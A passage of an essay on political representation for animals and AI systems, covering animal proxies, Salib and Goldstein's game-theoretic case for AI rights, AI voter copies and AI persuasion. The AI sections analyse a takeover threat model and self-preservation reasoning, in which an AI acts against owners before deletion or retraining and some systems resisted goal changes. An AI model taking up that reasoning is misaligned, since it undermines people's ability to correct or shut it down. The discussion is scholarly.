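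Motoarcă argues that incumbents would agree to his proposal because it is less demanding than a ban on harming animals. He compares it to putting gun policy to a vote instead of demanding that guns be banned. People who would reject the ban might accept the vote because the outcome is open. This could work where the outcome is uncertain, as it was when Uruguay's politicians enfranchised women. But Motoarcă also argues that animals' interests are simple and obvious, so humans can vote for them reliably. If he is right, a chicken farmer can easily predict how the chickens' proxies will vote. The farmer then has as much reason to oppose giving the proxies votes as to oppose a ban on harming animals, unless they would have too few votes to matter.

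Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan draw a different objection to his view from the supposed simplicity of animals' interests. If everyone knows what animals need, the law can list it and proxies are unnecessary. If people disagree, bullfighters and factory farmers can claim to be the animals' true representatives, and there is no neutral way to reject that claim. They add that proxies chosen by a majority would share its prejudices. Such proxies might forbid minorities to eat dogs while letting everyone else eat pigs, and would probably do little for rats. Parents can speak for a child because they know and love that child, but no committee can know and love millions of hens in that way.

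The danger of capture is a serious objection, but the claim that proxies would be unnecessary is weaker, because a list of needs does not determine how much a farmer must spend on meeting them, and someone has to argue the animals' side each time. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan would rather put animals' basic rights in a constitution, out of reach of majorities. That avoids the problem of choosing proxies but makes it harder to explain why incumbents would agree, since a constitutional right usually needs more support than an ordinary law. Motoarcă accepts that his scheme guarantees nothing but calls it "better than nothing". Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan think it could leave animals worse off if people voting in their name approved cruelty.

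Vink examines the choice of proxies in most detail and sets five requirements. Animals must have a formal place in democratic institutions, humans must be bound to consider them, and animals' interests must count separately from those of humans. Humans must represent animals, since animals cannot represent themselves. Finally, a state owes this to every sentient animal on its territory, even a shorebird passing through on migration.

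Proxies would need wide discretion to meet these requirements. Vink gives the example of dogs that want to enter a park where a fatal disease is spreading. A good proxy has to overrule them, so she thinks proxies should pursue animals' interests and not simply their wishes. Proxies also have to choose between animals whose interests conflict, such as foxes and rabbits. The more discretion proxies have, the more easily they can abuse it.

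Vink thinks none of the checks she considers is good enough. If humans elected the proxies, the proxies would try to please humans. Limiting them to a single term would remove the hope of re-election, but voters would still choose candidates who suited them. Screening candidates, for instance by preferring vets and excluding butchers, cannot keep out every insincere one and may exclude reasonable opinions about what animals need. A review board would itself need reviewing. Courts would have to decide political questions about which they have no special knowledge. Unelected proxies would weaken voters' control over the government.

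Vink concludes that animals have better prospects in court than in parliament, because judges have a duty to be impartial and politicians do not. But judges apply laws that legislators write. Vink bases her hope that legislators will protect animals on how far democracies have already adapted to new ideas of equality, so she too relies on the persuasion account. Unlike animals, the excluded groups in most of those earlier cases could help bring about the change.

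Kymlicka and Donaldson care more about changing how people learn what animals want than about appointing someone to speak for them. They would treat wild animals as peoples with their own territory, and city animals such as pigeons as residents. Domesticated animals would be citizens, because humans brought them into society and made them dependent. These citizens would have rights to health care and retirement, and duties such as not biting. Donaldson goes further in *Animal Agora* (2020) and calls for public spaces where animals can help shape a shared society themselves.

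Humans would still have to interpret what the animals did. Green Mountain College said that moving to a sanctuary would be so stressful for Bill and Lou that they would be better off dead. Kymlicka and Donaldson's remedy is to give animals real choices and see what they do. They expect that, given the choice, many horses would spend less time with people and many dogs would spend more. These choices would give outsiders some evidence for checking an interpreter's claims, which a committee vote does not. But the remedy leaves open who could overrule an interpreter who ignores that evidence.

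Kymlicka and Donaldson argue from consistency that humans should agree. They think justice requires a society that has brought in people as slaves or bonded labourers to make them full members, and that the same holds for animals. But slave owners and their governments often had to be forced to accept that principle, and incumbents can reply that it applies only to humans. One contributor to GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals*, a debate on their ideas, objects that the conditions for such a shared politics do not yet exist, since opponents of industrial farming have not been able to reverse it.

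Incumbents have so far agreed to much weaker bodies. Spain has had a directorate-general for animal rights since 2020, and Britain set up an animal sentience committee in 2022. According to an assessment in the Irish Times' *Some people believe animals should have political representation. But which animals?* (2024), the Spanish body has limited power but was instrumental in the 2023 animal welfare law. The British committee can investigate how policies affect animals and ask the minister for answers. Neither body votes in parliament, so incumbents could create them without giving up control over what parliament decides.

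## What the four accounts imply for AI systems

Unlike animals, AI systems can write a petition, take part in a debate and compare party manifestos. But if they can neither threaten existing voters nor reward them with votes, they have no more leverage than animals, and could get the vote only if existing voters were persuaded to grant it.

This premise may not hold, because a group can reward politicians before it has the vote. British suffragists did so when they raised money and found organisers for Labour. An AI system that talks with millions of voters could influence far more of them than the suffragists could. For now, this leverage belongs mainly to the companies that own and train the systems.

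Whether AI systems could threaten anyone depends on how well people can control them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) distinguishes three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals. A moderate-power system might win a conflict with humanity but would risk a great deal by starting one. A high-power system could win while losing almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems low-power, but they cite tests in which some systems resisted attempts to change their goals.

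Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests, in the sense that things can go well or badly for it. The persuasion account depends on the answer, but the threat account doesn't, because a system that pursues a goal can do harm whether or not it feels anything.

### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein consider a capable AI system whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner can legally delete or retrain the system and has good reason to, since a more obedient one would make better use of the same computers. A system that can plan ahead therefore has reason to act before the owner does.

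Their model has two players, humans and AI systems, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. AI systems attack by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals.

| What happens | Humans get | AI systems get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000 | 0 |
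| Only AI systems attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack, although both would be better off if neither did. Threats of punishment don't change this, because a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

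A legal right not to be deleted could help in some cases. Suppose humans still make the systems work for them, but the right moves 1,500 of the 5,000 to the systems. The systems then get more by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and humans get more from this arrangement (3,500) than from leaving the systems alone (3,000). This works only if the systems receive more than 1,000 and humans keep more than 3,000, so the total must exceed 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that no such right can keep the peace if the total is 3,999. Even when the right works, everything the systems gain comes out of the humans' share, so the systems have reason to doubt that humans will keep honoring it (the commitment problem).

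Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A system could agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court would enforce the contract. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, and trade can continue indefinitely unless one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

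This calculation gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but discounting can defeat the argument. If each trade counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30. For endless trade to be worth more than 5,000, each trade must count for more than 0.9994 times as much as the one before. Frequent trade can meet this condition. If the two sides trade every day and give each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, endless trade is worth about 10,400. So the argument works only if a year's trade is worth a lot compared with what an attacker could seize.

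The vote makes a promise believable by letting the poor set taxes themselves. Contract rights work differently, because AI systems that held them would have no say over the law and would have to rely on humans' wish to keep trading. They would be more like workers who can threaten revolt nearly every year. The elite can keep paying such workers without ever giving them the vote.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AI systems. If politics mainly divides up money, giving AI systems votes would be another transfer at humans' expense. But votes could protect their other rights, since a human parliament might otherwise tax their property until it was worthless. Salib and Goldstein point out, however, that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts without the vote, because governments benefit from their business. Their version of the threat account therefore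 supports property rights for AI systems much more clearly than it supports the franchise.

### Would either side keep its promise?

Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but they can't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the loser could no longer sue. Contract rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If endless trade is worth 6,000, each side should choose trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,400, that threshold rises to about 84 per cent.

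AI systems currently have little reason to trust humans. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that they have no remedy against people who break an agreement. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while humans could still exploit the systems freely, because giving up that advantage would signal good faith. But they also reassure readers that people would probably override these rights after a frightening incident, and rights that are easier to withdraw are weaker evidence of humans' intentions.

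Humans have at least as much reason to distrust AI systems, whose power may keep growing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a moderate-power system could trade peacefully, use its earnings to become a high-power system and then attack. They would therefore give AI systems duties along with the rights. The systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, would have to disclose information to regulators, and could not spend money on weapons or political influence. The ban on political spending would forbid the kind of help that British suffragists gave Labour.

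Humans must also have something to offer in return. Salib and Goldstein compare a powerful AI system to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could complete her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI system might likewise hire people for work it could do better itself, depending on which resource it is short of. If it is short of advanced computer chips, it could gain by employing people, who don't need chips to live. But a system short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive.

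*Against Coercion* (2026) adds that AI systems might respect a legal order because it protects them from each other. Salib and Goldstein leave this out by treating all AI systems as one player. That protection would be a good reason for loyalty if the systems had conflicting goals, but a much weaker one if most were copies working together.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that a specially built AI system, a "treaty bot", could enforce an agreement between parties that distrust each other. The less technically able party would design it and the more able party would inspect it, which makes it harder for the more able party to hide a flaw in it. If humans were the less able party, they would still need to know how to build such a system.

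### Is danger a reason to grant rights?

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights reduce the danger only from moderately powerful systems. People can control weaker systems without granting them rights, and the most powerful systems would not need to trade with people. Since it will be hard to tell when a system has become moderately powerful, Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late.

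The history of the franchise gives less reason to expect this response. Russian peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often, and Britain used soldiers and special constables against the Chartists. While AI systems are weak, they are easy to shut down, and people who expect them to become stronger have reason to do it soon. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade could outweigh this reason, but that again depends on the size of those gains.

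AI developers can decide not to build a dangerous system, or try to give it different goals, whereas nineteenth-century elites could not choose whether a working class existed. Salib and Goldstein agree that a ban on dangerous systems might be wise, but they see many political and practical obstacles. If a ban were feasible, voters would have no reason under the threat account to share power with systems they could decline to create.

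Giving AI systems rights need not prevent people from switching them off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that recognising AI systems as legal persons would not entitle them to do whatever they like, and that taking one offline temporarily need not cause it lasting harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process can reconcile AI rights with a power to shut systems down.

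### Parties that could make their own voters

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that because software is easy to copy, digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and with equal votes they could control the government. Whoever made the copies could also choose how they were likely to vote.

Suppose a country has 100 human voters, of whom 48 support party A and 52 support party B. Each AI system gets one vote and supports the same party as its maker.

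| AI voters | Votes for A | Votes for B | Humans' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 52 | 100% |
| A's supporters make 5 | 53 | 52 | 95% |
| B's supporters respond with 10 | 53 | 62 | 87% |
| Each side has made 1,000 | 1,048 | 1,052 | 5% |

Five copies are enough to change the result, which gives the other party a strong reason to make more. By the last row, elections depend on who can afford the most computers. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, so that people gain less by making them.

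Shulman and Bostrom offer another solution, first for humans who could duplicate themselves. A person who makes copies might have to share one vote with them. If a supporter of A made five copies, each of the six would have a sixth of a vote, and B would still win by 52 to 48. Nobody could gain votes by copying, but each copy would have very little say. Under the same rule, AI systems made by a company might have no votes at all, since companies have none to share.

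Giving one vote to each group of identical copies would not solve the problem either. A developer could make small changes to each copy and claim that they were all different voters.

Parties have seldom been able to rely on the voters they enfranchised, as the British Conservatives found when they lost the 1868 election. A party whose allies trained the AI systems it enfranchised would have much less to fear. Its opponents would therefore resist unless they could create AI voters of their own. Politicians could set party advantage aside, as Uruguay's did over women's suffrage, only if nobody could predict or control how the systems would vote.

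Developers could also make AI voters who want to protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds that support human rights and privileges. They ask whether designing minds to consent in this way would be wrong, and suggest asking how we would judge similar plans to shape children's preferences. Existing voters would lose little by admitting such minds. But if designers had settled in advance what the minds would support, giving them the vote would mainly give the designers more power.

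Under the public-goods account, AI systems would have one advantage over animals because they could compare politicians' promises. But a candidate might win the votes of a thousand identical copies of one system with a single favour, such as cheap computing time. Giving AI systems the vote could therefore bring favours back, as could giving votes to proxies for animals.

### AI systems as their own advocates

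AI systems can already argue more persuasively than very skilled humans, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions and spent about eight hours preparing. Both the debaters and the AI systems then tried to change people's minds in text conversations.

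The debaters moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

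The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can provide, and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In the experiments, the AI systems argued about British policy questions or appealed for a children's charity. None argued for its own rights, and listeners might be more suspicious of a speaker who stood to gain. But if AI systems became equally persuasive about their own rights, they could win support that animals cannot ask for.

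Whether they deserved that support would depend partly on the kind of argument they made. Mill could argue for women's suffrage as a man because anyone could check whether Parliament was applying its principles consistently. An AI system could make a similar argument about its own exclusion, and the argument would be as strong as if a person had made it. But if the system said that it suffers or wants to vote, listeners would have to rely on its word.

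Training makes what an AI system says weak evidence of whether it has interests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has interests. If a system with interests would ask for the vote 90 per cent of the time, and one without them would do so 30 per cent of the time, hearing the request should raise this chance to 25 per cent. If developers have trained both kinds to ask for the vote 90 per cent of the time, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Training a system to deny that it has interests makes its denials equally uninformative.

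The women who signed the 1866 petition gave better evidence of what they wanted than an AI system would by making a similar request, because nobody had designed the women to sign. Kymlicka and Donaldson propose giving animals real choices and watching what they do. This would also be less reliable for AI systems than for animals, since training can shape an AI system's choices as well as its words.

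An AI system's description of itself may reflect legal requirements as well as the developer's wishes. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that a law signed in October 2026 forbids developers to design chatbots that pretend to be human when talking to children. The law protects children from deception and doesn't address AI rights.

Persuasive AI could also make people more cautious about listening to it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to extremely persuasive systems, for instance by having other AI systems help protect people. Such limits could prevent manipulation but also keep people from hearing an AI system's justified complaint.

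Uncertainty about interests makes the condition for sympathy (w × b > c) harder to meet. If a vote is worth 10 to an outsider and existing voters lose 1 by granting it, a w of just over 0.1 is enough. But if voters thought an AI system had only a 10 per cent chance of having interests, the expected benefit would fall to 1. Then w would have to exceed 1, which means voters would have to care more about the system than about themselves. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans will grant rights out of kindness when they lose by doing so, and cite factory farming as a reason.

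If some AI systems have interests, ignoring those interests could cause enormous harm, because developers can run so many copies. That would be a strong reason to protect the systems, but protection need not include a vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early systems so that people can compensate them later, when it is safer to do so. Earlier societies could not preserve copies of the animals or people they mistreated.

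### Who belongs to the people who rule?

Democratic theorists often say that people should have a vote if a decision affects them or if they are subject to the resulting laws. *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* (Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg, 2022) argues that neither principle is enough. A chess program has a goal in a loose sense, and regulations that affect how people use the program can help or hinder that goal. But a virus also has goals in this sense, and hardly anyone thinks it should vote.

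Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore add two conditions. The first, political patiency, means having the properties that give a being political standing. These may include sentience, the ability to feel. The second, political agency, means being capable of intentional political action or judgment. They assume that a future AI system should have a vote if it resembles humans in every way that matters for democracy, whatever it is made of.

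Animals and AI systems raise opposite difficulties under these conditions. Many animals can clearly suffer, but they can't judge a party's programme. An AI system can analyse the programme in detail, but it is unclear whether it is exercising political judgment of its own or has any interests at stake. Spain and Germany have enfranchised some people who can't make a political choice, so existing voters don't always require agency. But those people were already citizens, and nobody doubted that they had interests.

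People who support legal rights for sentient AI may still oppose creating it. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 38 per cent of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI. The legal rights that respondents supported could also fall far short of a vote.

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons. These laws are an obstacle to the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, and to any claim to the vote. A later legislature could repeal them, but only humans would elect that legislature.
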